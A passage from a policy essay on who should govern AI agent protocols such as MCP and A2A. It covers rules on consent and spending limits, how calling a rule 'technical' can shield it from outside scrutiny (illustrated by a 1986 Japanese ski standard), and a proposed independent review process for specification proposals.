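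Better expertise won't settle disagreements about consent and disclosure. A legislature could decide that an agent must ask before it spends more than a certain sum, and MCP's maintainers could then design the message that carries the answer. A standards body that gave users and other affected people real votes might also be fit to make such rules, though it would have less authority than an elected legislature.

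One could defend MCP's SHOULD by arguing that a body without the authority to settle how much control people have over their agents may be right to offer advice and leave the decision to others. This is a better defence of the refusal rule than any its maintainers appear to have given. But it leaves the decision to the companies that make host applications, which have no more authority over the people affected than the maintainers do. The defence would work if the maintainers said openly that lawmakers should decide the question, and gave lawmakers a format in which a host could record whether it had asked the user.

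That last suggestion shows why the table's categories are hard to separate. A field for recording consent would be part of the message format, but leaving it out makes any rule on consent harder to enforce. A2A's use of free text for requests is also a format choice, and it makes unwanted purchases harder to block. The installation rule concerns both security and consent. If only technical rules are exempt from outside scrutiny, companies have a reason to call their preferences technical. In 1986, for example, Japan adopted a safety standard for skis at the request of its own young ski industry. Büthe and Mattli report that the official reason was that Japanese snow was different, but no foreign manufacturer's skis met the standard.

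These cases show that sorting rules by their subject or by where they appear in the specification doesn't work. Sorting them by their effects works better. The ski standard looked technical, but anyone who asked whom it would shut out could have seen the problem. Many rules are also easy to classify despite the few hard cases, such as the 128-character limit on tool names, which doesn't need a parliament to decide it.

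It is harder to decide who should apply the test. If MCP's maintainers alone decide which proposals affect people outside the project, they can keep any question for themselves by calling it a matter of format. One remedy would be to require each SEP to include a statement of who could be worse off under it, and to let anyone dispute that statement before a reviewer who doesn't work for a platinum member. The reviewer would only need the power to delay a disputed proposal until the maintainers had published their reasons and heard from the people it affected. Reviews would need a deadline, because companies might use them to stall a competitor's proposals. They would also miss rules that nobody proposes to change, which currently include the refusal rule, unless outsiders could request a review of the existing text.
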